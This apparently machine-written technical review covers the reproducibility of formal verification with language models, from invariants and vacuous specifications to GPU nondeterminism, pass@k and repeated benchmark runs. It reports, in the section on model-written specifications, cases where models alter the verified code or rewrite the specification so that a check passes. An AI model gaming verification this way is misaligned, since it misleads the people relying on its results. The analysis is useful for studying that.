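# Reproducibility of Formal Verification Results Produced with Large Language Models

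## Where the language model sits and what "reproducible" can mean

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software, hardware or a theorem meets a precise statement of what it should do, with a computer program checking the proof. Engineers use it where mistakes can do serious harm, as in avionics, processor firmware and contracts that hold money on a blockchain. The obstacle has long been the labour of stating the requirement in logic and supplying the intermediate facts that the checking program cannot find unaided. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do this writing. The model writes a text, called the artefact, and a separate program, called the checker, accepts or rejects it.

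Language models usually generate text partly at random, and providers change the models and the machines that run them, so the same request can produce a different artefact later. How much this matters depends mostly on which part of the verification the model does. A different proof of the same theorem does not change what has been proved, but a different version of the theorem statement may.

### Specifications, checkers and solvers

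A specification is the formal statement of what a program or theorem must satisfy. For a single procedure, it usually consists of a precondition, which the caller must guarantee beforehand, and a postcondition, which the procedure must guarantee when it returns. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks them with the keywords `requires` and `ensures`.

A model checker explores the states that a system can reach and looks for one that breaks the specification. (The "model" here is a mathematical model of the system, not a language model.) Most real programs have too many states for a full search, so a bounded model checker follows the program only to a fixed depth k. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of one such tool co-written by the tool's lead developer, explains that the checker unrolls the program k times, negates the property, and passes the resulting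 formula to a solver. Any values that make the formula true reveal a concrete bug. If there are none, the program is safe up to depth k, but longer executions remain unchecked unless a further technique, k-induction, covers them.

The solver is often an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a logical formula about integers, arrays, floating-point numbers and similar data. Verifiers for annotated code also use SMT solvers. For example, OpenJML, a verifier for Java, turns an annotated program into logical obligations and sends them to an SMT solver, which tries to prove each one for all inputs and all paths (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026, *Spec-Harness*). Solvers sometimes run out of time or stop without an answer, so a checker's verdict can be verified, refuted or undecided.

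In proof assistants such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, often with the help of elaborate search programs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. According to the online explainer *What is the kernel?*, the kernel is kept small so that anyone who wants to believe the proof can ignore possible bugs in the search and trust only the checker. This principle is named after the mathematician de Bruijn. The design suits language models well because the author's unreliability no longer matters once the kernel has accepted a proof.

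### A loop and its invariant

The program below takes a whole number n ≥ 0 and counts x up to n while y grows twice as fast.

```
x = 0
y = 0
while x < n:
    x += 1
    y += 2
```

Its specification is that y = 2n when the loop ends. A bounded model checker that unrolls the loop ten times settles the matter for n from 0 to 10 and leaves n = 11 open. A proof for every n needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and again after every pass. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, set out the three checks that a proposed invariant must pass. For the invariant "y = 2x and x ≤ n" they go like this:

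- *Establishment*: the invariant holds at the start. With x = y = 0 it reads 0 = 0 and 0 ≤ n, and the precondition supplies n ≥ 0.
- *Preservation*: if the invariant holds and x < n, so that another pass begins, it still holds after that pass. The pass turns x into x + 1 and y into y + 2. From y = 2x we get y + 2 = 2(x + 1), and from x < n we get x + 1 ≤ n, because both are whole numbers.
- *Implication*: when the loop stops, the invariant yields the goal. The loop stops once x ≥ n. Together with x ≤ n this gives x = n, and hence y = 2n.

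If we drop the half about n and keep only "y = 2x", establishment and preservation still hold, which is what makes an invariant inductive, but implication fails. After the loop, the solver has only y = 2x and x ≥ n, and the values n = 3, x = 5, y = 10 satisfy both while violating y = 6. The program never reaches that state, but "y = 2x" does not rule it out, so the proof cannot be completed.

An invariant can also be true and still fail earlier, at the preservation check. "y ≤ 2n" holds at every pass of the real loop, but the check also covers states the loop never reaches. One such state is n = 3, x = 0, y = 6, where one more pass gives y = 8, which exceeds 2n = 6.

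Language models make both of these mistakes. Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o for invariants to prove that a variable a ends between −m and m in a C loop. The loop runs while j ≤ m, with the counter j increasing from 1 and a moving up or down by one at each pass. The model gave the correct relation between a and j and the lower bound on j, but it omitted the upper bound, j ≤ m + 1, so the proof failed even though every statement it wrote was true. When the researchers replied only that the invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced the relation between a and j with the goal itself, which fails the preservation check. It added the missing bound after they pointed to the exact faulty step in its reasoning, the leap from j > m to j = m + 1.

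The three checks show that the goal holds *if* the loop ends. The University of Scranton's *SE 504 Formal Methods and Models* notes that termination must be proved separately, using a quantity that decreases on every pass but cannot decrease forever. Here, n − x is such a quantity.

### Invariants, proofs and repairs

Suppose a person has fixed the specification, y = 2n, and the model supplies the invariant. In the method Dantas and colleagues describe for ESBMC, the model receives the loop, its surrounding code and the property, and proposes candidate invariants. The checker keeps the inductive ones and returns the others for another try. Three runs on the same claim might produce "y = 2x and x ≤ n", the equivalent "y = 2x and y ≤ 2n", and just "y = 2x". The first two runs end in a verified program and the third in a failed attempt. A bad candidate can waste one or more calls to the model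 or leave a true claim unproved, but it cannot get a false claim verified unless the checker has a bug.

With proofs, too, the theorem stays fixed while the model tries different arguments, and the kernel accepts or rejects each one. Success and overhead vary, and the overhead can be considerable. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to annotate 110 Dafny programs over several rounds of repair. The verified programs were 63.2% longer than expert-written ones, mostly because helper statements accumulated over the rounds. An automatic clean-up reduced the excess to 10.6% without changing any verdict.

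A model can also repair the program. Suppose the loop condition is mistakenly `x <= n`, so the loop runs one extra time and ends with y = 2n + 2. The checker returns the counterexample n = 0, y = 2. ESBMC-AI, the repair tool built on ESBMC, puts the source code, the violated property and the counterexample into a prompt, asks a model for a corrected program and checks the result again. One run may restore `x < n`, while another may keep `x <= n` and start x at 1. Both patches pass because they give y = 2n, but they leave x at n and n + 1 respectively. The difference matters if later code reads x, but the specification doesn't constrain x's final value. Dantas and colleagues note more generally that a passing repair guarantees the checked property, not everything the programmer intended. Repair differs somewhat from the other two jobs because the requirement on y is fixed, but the program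 that meets it can change from run to run.

### When the model writes the specification

The fourth job is autoformalisation, which means translating a requirement from ordinary language into a formal statement. SpecVerify, for instance, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to formalise engineering requirements and ESBMC to check them. Variation has a different effect here than in the first three jobs.

A model might translate the requirement "y must end up as twice n" as y ≥ n. The weak invariant y = 2x is then enough for the proof. When the loop stops, x ≥ n, so y = 2x ≥ 2n, and 2n ≥ n because n ≥ 0 and the loop never changes n. The checker correctly reports "verified", but the claim it verified is not the requirement. A loop that adds 1 or 5 to y at each pass would also satisfy y ≥ n. If the model writes y = 2n on the next run and offers the same invariant, the proof fails. Scoring the two runs by their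 verdicts therefore favors the one with the wrong specification.

The beginners' guide on Dafny's website has a small example of the same problem. A procedure for computing absolute values has the postcondition that its result is at least 0. The program still verifies if the procedure's body is replaced with one that always returns 0.

Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had passed OpenJML, nearly all of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 1,888 cases the output was the original method with no annotation. The results varied widely by prompting method. About a third of the specifications from two of the methods lacked a postcondition, compared with 2.6% from another. Specifications that have a postcondition can still be weak. One verified specification, for a method that swaps the case of a letter, required only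 that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, not necessarily the matching one, and did not constrain the result for any other character. Misu and colleagues also tested specifications against correct outputs and deliberately altered ones. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications both held on most of the correct outputs and rejected most of the wrong ones.

In a more extreme case, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 with an existing method for generating Dafny programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. This is weak evidence about the model's ability, because the method's prompt, which they copied word for word, shows an example with no postcondition and puts the expected results in test statements that Dafny assumes instead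 of proving. It does show that a method can have a high verification rate even when most of its programs have no postcondition to prove. In their own system, which accepts a program only if its postcondition refers to a separate specification, 11.48% of the verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.82% on another still failed hidden tests. A faulty specification is the likely cause in many of those cases, though a failed test cannot prove it.

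These counts cover many tasks. Faria and colleagues give the clearest illustration of variation between attempts at one task. The task was a method that searches an array for a value and returns an index where the value occurs, or −1 if it is absent. In different attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three postconditions. One was right, one was too weak because it also allowed results below −1, and one was too strong because it demanded the first occurrence, which the informal description did not require. Dafny verified the method body against all three, and only the accompanying test assertions distinguished them. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such variation occurs. Their overall result is much more reassuring. When they compared one generated specification per program with the expert's, 106 of 110 were logically equivalent. However, nearly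 all of those specifications had first been required to pass test assertions, and most projects have no such filter.

A model can also change the claim when it should not. Asked to repair the loop with `x <= n`, it could leave the code unchanged and rewrite the specification as y = 2n + 2. Misu and colleagues found that 5.6% of their verified specifications came with altered code, usually an altered method body, so OpenJML had verified a different program. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which concerns a verifier for C, includes an inspection of each output for changes to the source code or the given pre- and postconditions, for the same reason. Lean has a tool called comparator that checks for changed statements automatically. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes how a trusted person first writes a file with the theorem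 statements, and comparator then accepts a submitted proof only if its statements, and every definition they use, match that file exactly. Someone must still judge whether the original statement is right because, as the manual puts it, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

### Replay and regeneration

"Reproducible" can mean several things here, and the standard vocabulary does not separate them. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the original authors' artefacts, and "replicated" when the group develops its own. (Until that year, ACM used the two words the other way round.) A group that downloads a saved proof and checks it has reproduced the result. The definitions apply less clearly to a group that sends the authors' prompts to the same model,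 because it uses the authors' artefacts but gets an invariant they never saw.

We call the first of these replay and the second regeneration. Replay means checking a saved artefact again without using the model. Anyone who has the saved "y = 2x and x ≤ n" can repeat the three checks, even after the provider has withdrawn the model that wrote it. Lean users replay proofs routinely. The tool lean4checker runs stored proofs through the kernel again, and comparator can run them through several independently written kernels. Replay can still go wrong if the checker has changed in the meantime, but the language model doesn't cause that.

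Regeneration means running the model again on the same input and checking the new output. The requirement can be that the model produces the same text or that the check gives the same verdict. Requiring the same text is stricter and mostly less useful. Monday's and Tuesday's invariants, for example, are different strings with the same meaning, and both prove the goal. In the comparison by Faria and colleagues, 106 specifications matched the expert's, but only 12 did so word for word. That study compares a model with a person, not two runs of a model, but it suggests how many ways there are to write the same condition.

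*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) states this in general terms. Two outputs y and y′ are equivalent for a process when π(y) = π(y′), where π extracts the properties of an output that later steps use. In the loop, π can be the verdict alone for an invariant under a fixed specification. For a patch, π must also include anything else that later code relies on, such as the final value of x. For a specification, π has to be its meaning.

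In that last case, counting verdicts is misleading. The model may generate the specification y ≥ n in one run and y = 2n, with a sufficient invariant, in the next. Both results are "verified", so a study that records only verdicts will report perfect agreement between two different claims. A solver can detect the difference by checking whether each specification implies the other. For n ≥ 0, y = 2n implies y ≥ n, but the reverse fails at n = 1, y = 1.

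### Where the variation comes from

Dantas and colleagues divide the variation in such pipelines into three forms and give the remedies available for each. They regard this variation as an obstacle to certification. Their classification is part of a research agenda, and they report no measurements for it. The first three rows of the table are their three forms, and the fourth row covers what surrounds the model and the checker.

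| Form | What differs between two runs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Nothing the user has changed: same model, prompt and settings | Temperature 0 and a fixed random seed, though some variation may persist |
| Version variation | The model, after an update or a replacement | Pin one version, or keep results labelled by version so that regressions show up |
| Wording variation | The phrasing of the input, with its meaning intact | No specific one; the survey calls this form the least tractable |
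| Environment variation | Hardware, serving software, solver and library versions, time limits | Record them all and hold them fixed |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At 0, the model should always choose the most likely word.

The forms are harder to separate in practice than in theory. If a provider updates a model without announcing it, the customer gets a different answer under the same model name and will probably attribute the difference to run-to-run variation. Wording variation is also hard to isolate, because somebody has to decide whether two phrasings mean the same thing, and for an informal requirement that is often unclear.

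Environment variation affects both the checker and the model. The checker's result can depend on its time limit. Faria and colleagues gave Dafny one minute per program, while Misu and colleagues gave OpenJML five. A proof that needs two minutes would be undecided under the shorter limit and verified under the longer one, even though the artefact is the same. Mandl and colleagues note that a hosted model can return different results even under settings meant to make it deterministic, because of small numerical effects in the computation and the way a server groups requests from different users into batches. A customer can set the temperature to 0 but cannot control the batching.

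## Controlled experiments on the model's hardware and serving software

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score y for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(y/T), where T is the temperature. At temperature 0, the software instead takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

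Greedy decoding should produce the same invariant every time. It often doesn't, because of the numerical and batching effects mentioned in the previous section.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. BF16, the 16-bit format that model servers commonly use, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In that order, the first two cancel and the total is 0.2002, the BF16 value closest to 0.2. If 0.2 comes second, 0.1 + 0.2 rounds to 0.3008, and subtracting 0.1 and rounding again gives 0.2012. The totals also differ in 32-bit arithmetic, but only around the eighth decimal place.

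Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that a common explanation for why the order of additions changes between two identical requests is mostly wrong for text generation. The explanation, a version of which Yuan and colleagues give, is that the many cores of a GPU, the processor that runs the model, work in parallel, and whichever core finishes first adds its number first. But multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, even though the cores work in parallel.

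The post attributes the variation to batch size instead, meaning the number of requests that the server processes together. When there are many requests, each core can add up one row of numbers from start to finish. When there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each row among several cores and adds their partial sums at the end. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding. Since the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, a customer's results can vary between runs even though the server is, strictly speaking, deterministic. The disagreement about the cause doesn't affect the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who changed the batch size and the hardware directly.

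These rounding differences usually have no visible effect because the top token is well ahead of the rest, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model then continued from a different word, which affected everything it wrote afterwards.

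Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. At the next token the answers diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". By the end of 1,000 tokens there were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, saw the same pattern with a smaller model. Answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly any tokens matched after the first difference.

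Most such changes are harmless in prose, but they can matter more in a formal artefact. If a near-tie changed ≤ to < in the counting loop's invariant, "y = 2x and x ≤ n", the invariant would be false at the start of the loop when n = 0, so the checker would reject it.

Longer answers are more likely to change between runs. If each token has a probability p of changing, an answer of L tokens contains at least one change with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is 1 in 10,000, a 50-token invariant changes about 0.5% of the time, while 10,000 tokens of reasoning change 63% of the time. Reasoning models write their reasoning before the invariant, so a change early in the reasoning can affect the invariant. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, with values of p estimated from their own measurements.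 Its predictions were typically about one and a half times the rates they observed, which is close for a formula that treats every token alike.

### Changing the hardware on purpose

Yuan and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on maths and programming problems under greedy decoding. Each model answered every problem in 12 configurations, which differed only in the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests).

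The largest effect appeared in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. Across the 12 configurations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The paper's abstract reports these figures as "up to 9% variation" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. Readers could easily take them for the gap between the best and worst configurations, but that gap must have been larger.

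However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although the model wrote different text in different configurations for more than 90% of the problems. Most of the differences in the text did not change the final answer. The output length of the two models without long reasoning varied much less, by around 100 to 200 tokens on AIME'24, but their cap on output length was also far lower.

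Choosing a temperature above 0 does not avoid the problem. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities across repeated runs with different requests in the same batch. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, but those between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, so random sampling draws from slightly different probabilities each time. Averaging over more answers reduces the variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per AIME'24 problem, the Qwen-based reasoning model's mean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across configurations, and with 64 answers it fell to 0.37. The 32-bit version's standard deviation with 64 answers was no lower, at 0.74, so the remaining variation probably came from the sampling itself.

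### Hosted services

Most people who use language models for verification don't control the hardware. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much results vary for users of hosted models. They ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst of the ten runs. These models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current services.

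Their question-by-question results are more informative than the accuracy range. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's median accuracy on college mathematics was 69%. It answered 88% of the questions correctly in at least one run but only 44% in all ten, so the questions it solved changed a great deal from run to run. No question received identical text in all ten runs. On a much easier task, following directions to see whether a path returns to its start, the model chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, even though the text was identical for only 46%. Across the models, longer answers were associated with less agreement between runs.

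Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because they had no access to the providers' servers. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic, which fits the batching explanation.

Results look much steadier in a more recent case. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) describes repeated trials in which Claude Sonnet, served through Amazon's cloud at temperature 0, searched medical records for information that identifies patients. The F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms into one number, stayed between 0.905 and 0.910. The number of false alarms still ranged from 310 to 329 over five trials, so individual decisions changed between trials even though the score barely did. The task is too different from multiple-choice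 mathematics to show that newer models are steadier in general.

### Seeds and fingerprints

Providers have offered two features for customers who want repeatable output. A seed fixes the random numbers that the server uses to draw tokens, so it helps only above temperature 0. It does not affect rounding. A system fingerprint is a code that identifies the provider's current configuration.

Model providers promise little reproducibility. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers "(mostly) deterministic" output to customers who keep the seed and every other parameter the same. OpenAI's guide to the seed parameter adds that the fingerprint may change a few times a year as the company updates its servers, and that answers can occasionally differ even when the seed, parameters and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which documents the same settings, calls some variability in that situation "not uncommon".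 Cohere warns that model updates may invalidate a seed, and Anthropic's software documentation states that even a temperature of 0.0 will not give fully deterministic results.

A fingerprint is still worth saving. If two runs disagree and their fingerprints differ, a change on the provider's side is a likely cause. If the fingerprints match, batching is more likely. But customers can learn from a new fingerprint only that something has changed, and they can't use it to restore the old configuration.

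Some of these controls are also disappearing. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore the temperature setting, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum complains that the company's newer Responses interface has no seed and that the older one lists it as deprecated. Researchers therefore can't follow the usual advice for run-to-run variation, temperature 0 and a fixed seed, with some models they use for verification, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote the Dafny programs without postconditions that Vempaty and colleagues counted.

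### Making the server deterministic

Whoever runs the server can make results more reproducible. The methods below differ in what they hold fixed and in how much overhead they add. The overhead figures in the last column have different baselines, so they are not directly comparable.

| Method | Intended to work across | Differences left | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Batch sizes | None in 1,000 runs of one prompt | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests; 24–36% lower throughput in SGLang |
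| LLM-42 | Batch sizes | None, by design | Up to 11% of tokens recomputed, plus the checking pass |
| Full 32-bit arithmetic | Batch sizes, GPU types and numbers of GPUs | 2.2% of problems in one test | About twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | Batch sizes, GPU types and numbers of GPUs | Under 3.4% of problems | 34% less memory than full 32-bit |
| ReproFuse | Batch sizes and GPU types | At most 0.08% of problems | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

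A GPU kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three operations that add up long rows of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. In the attention operation, for example, the usual software varies the number of pieces it cuts a row into with the load. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so a row of 1,000 entries always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

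LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on this work. Gond and colleagues found that, in an early version, a single request for deterministic output forced its whole batch to use the slower kernels. Eleven ordinary requests ran at 931 tokens per second in total, but the rate fell to 415 when one of them needed deterministic output.

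Their own system, LLM-42, lets the server generate text normally and then recomputes the recent tokens in groups of a fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. If a recomputed token differs from the original, the server replaces the original, discards everything after it and continues from there. The user sees only tokens that have passed this check. Gond and colleagues call the second pass a verifier, but it checks only that the text matches the fixed-order calculation, not whether an invariant in the text is true. Requests that don't need determinism skip the pass, so the batch of eleven ran at 911 tokens per second. The researchers tested the system on one model with 8 billion parameters.

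Neither method makes two different types of GPU produce the same output. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for this purpose because its rounding errors are so small that they rarely change a token. Their LayerCast variant saves memory by storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before using it.

Cooper and colleagues explain why greater precision greatly reduces token changes but doesn't eliminate them. They compared the probabilities of the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions. At about 1% of positions, the top token was at most 10% more probable than the runner-up, and at about 1 in 10,000 it was at most 0.1% more probable. In BF16, switching to another type of GPU typically shifted the ratio of the two probabilities by about 6%, which is enough to change which token ranks first in many close cases. Under LayerCast, the shift was only a few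 thousandths of a percent. Closer ties are rarer but still occur, so reducing the noise tenfold reduces the number of changed tokens about tenfold.

Cooper and colleagues' method, ReproFuse, makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order in the model's largest calculations. They tested it on three types of GPU with three models and four sets of maths and science problems. Without any remedy, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, the text differed for only one problem, and the final answer was the same. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to a calculation that ReproFuse does not cover.

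Some differences came from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs before and after midnight use different prompts. In tests that stretched over two days, this alone changed the results for up to 37.6% of problems. Anyone who had saved only the question, not the full prompt, would probably have attributed the differences to the GPUs.

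### What carries over to verification

None of these experiments ran a proof checker. The closest test was Yuan and colleagues' use of programming problems, where tests accept or reject each program. On the easiest set, the four models' accuracy in BF16 had standard deviations between 0.8 and 2.3 points across the 12 configurations. Proof checker results might vary less, because a checker accepts many differently worded invariants, or more, because one missing condition can make a proof fail. The mechanism should be the same for any long text, including proofs, but measuring its effect on verdicts requires repeated runs of verification tasks. Most of the controlled tests also used small models, and Yuan and colleagues list the lack of models above 70 billion parameters as a limitation.

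A deterministic server also makes mistakes repeatable. If the model once formalises "y must end up as twice n" as the weaker y ≥ n, it will do so on every run. A slightly reworded request is a new input and may lead to a different specification, even on a deterministic server. Repeated sampling at a higher temperature could show that the model usually writes y = 2n and that y ≥ n was an unlucky near-tie. A single greedy run would not show this. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs, with the mean and error bars, to anyone with the resources, and 32-bit greedy decoding to those who can run the model only once.

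## Experiments that run the same verification task several times

The most direct way to measure run-to-run variation in verification is to give a model the same task several times and check every result. Several groups have done this. Some report how often each task succeeded, while others report only the number of successes in each run, which can be the same even when the runs solved different tasks.

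### Success rates, solved sets and repeated success

The success rate of a run is the share of tasks it solves, and its solved set is the list of those tasks. If a benchmark has two tasks, A and B, and one run solves only A while another solves only B, both runs have a success rate of 50%, but their solved sets have no tasks in common. If both runs solve only A, their success rates are still 50%, but their solved sets are identical.

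High success rates limit such differences. Two runs that each solve 85% of the tasks must have at least 70% of the tasks in common, because each misses only 15%, whereas two runs that each solve 49% may have none in common.

When a task is run k times, pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For proofs of a fixed theorem, one success is enough, so pass@k measures what a user can get from k attempts. For specifications, which the checker can't validate, pass^k is the better guide to whether a user can rely on a single run.

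Researchers usually make n runs, count c successes, and estimate both measures from these. *Beyond Pass@k*, by Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), sets out the standard estimator for pass@k, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. The formula for pass^k follows from the same reasoning:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. C(n − c, k) counts the choices that contain only failures, and C(c, k) counts those that contain only successes. With four runs and two successes, there are six pairs of runs. One pair contains two failures and one contains two successes, so pass@2 is 5/6 and pass^2 is 1/6. Substituting the observed success rate of 1/2 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 3/4 for pass@2. That shortcut underestimates pass@2 on average, whereas the estimator is unbiased. For a whole benchmark, researchers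 average the results over all tasks.

The n in these formulas must count independent runs. Jiang and colleagues criticise evaluations that instead set n to the number of unit tests in one submission. Under that method, a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, although it is a single failed attempt. Counting the separate proof obligations of one program as runs would be the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues' own measure, "reliability@k", uses the correct n, but its name is misleading because it still calculates the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. A task that fails in four of eight runs gets a reliability@5 of 1, because any five of those runs include a success, while its pass^5 is 0.

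### Four runs on 500 software issues

The most detailed data on repeated runs come from *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The researchers built a formal specification of the correct behaviour for each issue, then gave all 500 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 four times in each of seven settings, with the same prompts and the same limit of 250 steps. The paper calls these runs "independent replays", but they are regenerations because the model writes everything afresh. The model ran with the provider's default sampling settings, so the results reflect both sampling randomness and any numerical effects on the server.

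In six of the settings, the model had to fix the issue with a patch that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Where the table lists a proof requirement, the model also had to write an implementation that Nagini, an SMT-based Python verifier, accepted. A panel of language models then checked that this implementation matched the patch. The last column, calculated from the number of successes for each task, gives the share of tasks whose result differed between two runs, averaged over the six possible pairs of runs.

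| Setting | Mean success rate | Lowest and highest run | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time | Differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specification or verifier | 85.1% | 84.4–86.0% | 89.8% | 79.0% | 5.8% |
| Model writes its own specification | 84.8% | 84.2–85.6% | 90.0% | 79.0% | 6.2% |
| Model writes its own specification, proof required | 84.4% | 83.0–85.2% | 90.6% | 76.6% | 7.7% |
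| Model knows which code to change | 92.3% | 91.4–93.0% | 96.2% | 86.4% | 5.3% |
| Model receives a correct specification | 96.5% | 96.2–96.8% | 98.6% | 93.0% | 3.1% |
| Model receives a correct specification, proof required | 95.5% | 95.2–95.8% | 98.0% | 91.8% | 3.4% |
| Specification synthesis (no patch) | 49.6% | 48.0–50.8% | 72.2% | 23.6% | 26.9% |

The success rates varied little across the four runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points in every setting, so they are a sound basis for comparing settings. Giving the model a correct specification raised the success rate by 11.4 points on average, with a gain in every run. Asking the model to write its own specification lowered the rate by 0.25 points on average, but the rate rose in some runs.

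The results for individual tasks were much less stable, especially in specification synthesis. In this setting, the model reads the issue and the code, then writes a specification and a small implementation to show that the specification can be met. Nagini checks the implementation. Three language-model judges then decide whether the specification is right. They can run the verifier on their own implementations and test the specification's assumptions against the real code.

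The mean success rate was 49.6%. If every task had that same chance in every run, 93.5% of tasks would succeed at least once in four runs, and only 6.1% would succeed every time. If instead each task always gave the same result, both figures would be 49.6%. The actual figures, 72.2% and 23.6%, lie between these extremes. The full distribution shows why:

| Successful runs out of four | Tasks observed | Tasks expected if all had the same chance |
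|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | 32 |
| 1 | 65 | 127 |
| 2 | 79 | 187 |
| 3 | 99 | 123 |
| 4 | 118 | 30 |

About half of the tasks gave the same result in all four runs. If every task had the same chance of success, most would have succeeded in one, two or three runs. The model can specify some issues almost always and others almost never, and for a large group in between, the result depends on the run. Four runs are too few to tell confidently which group a task belongs to. A task with an 80% chance of success succeeds in all four runs 41% of the time, so some of the 118 tasks would probably fail in a fifth run.

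On average, two runs gave different results for 135 of the 500 tasks. The success rate hardly changed because about as many tasks went from failure to success as from success to failure.

Nagini's verdicts show almost none of this variation. It accepted the model's implementation in 499 or 500 of the 500 tasks in every run. The runs differed in what the specifications meant. Of the 1,002 specifications that the judges rejected over the four runs, 95% failed on what Ma and colleagues call faithfulness, meaning that they did not constrain all the behaviour the issue required.

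Some of the variation comes from the judges. Two judges who read the same specification disagreed about 12% of the time. Majority votes of three judges should disagree less often than single judges, so judging probably explains less than half of the 27% difference between runs.

The paper's main text gives a success rate of 46.0% for specification synthesis with Nagini, but the appendix gives 49.2% for what it describes as the same run. This difference of 3.2 points is larger than the whole spread among the four runs.

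### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

Repeating a benchmark leaves the tasks unchanged, so it can't show how much the success rate would differ on other tasks of the same kind. Ma and colleagues estimate that uncertainty with the Wilson interval, a standard range for a percentage. For a rate p measured on n tasks, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. For the first run of specification synthesis, p is 0.492 and n is 500, so the interval runs from 44.8% to 53.6%. If the 500 issues were a random sample of all similar issues, the success rate over all of them would probably lie in that range. The benchmark's issues are a selected set from a few projects, so the range for Python software in general should be wider.

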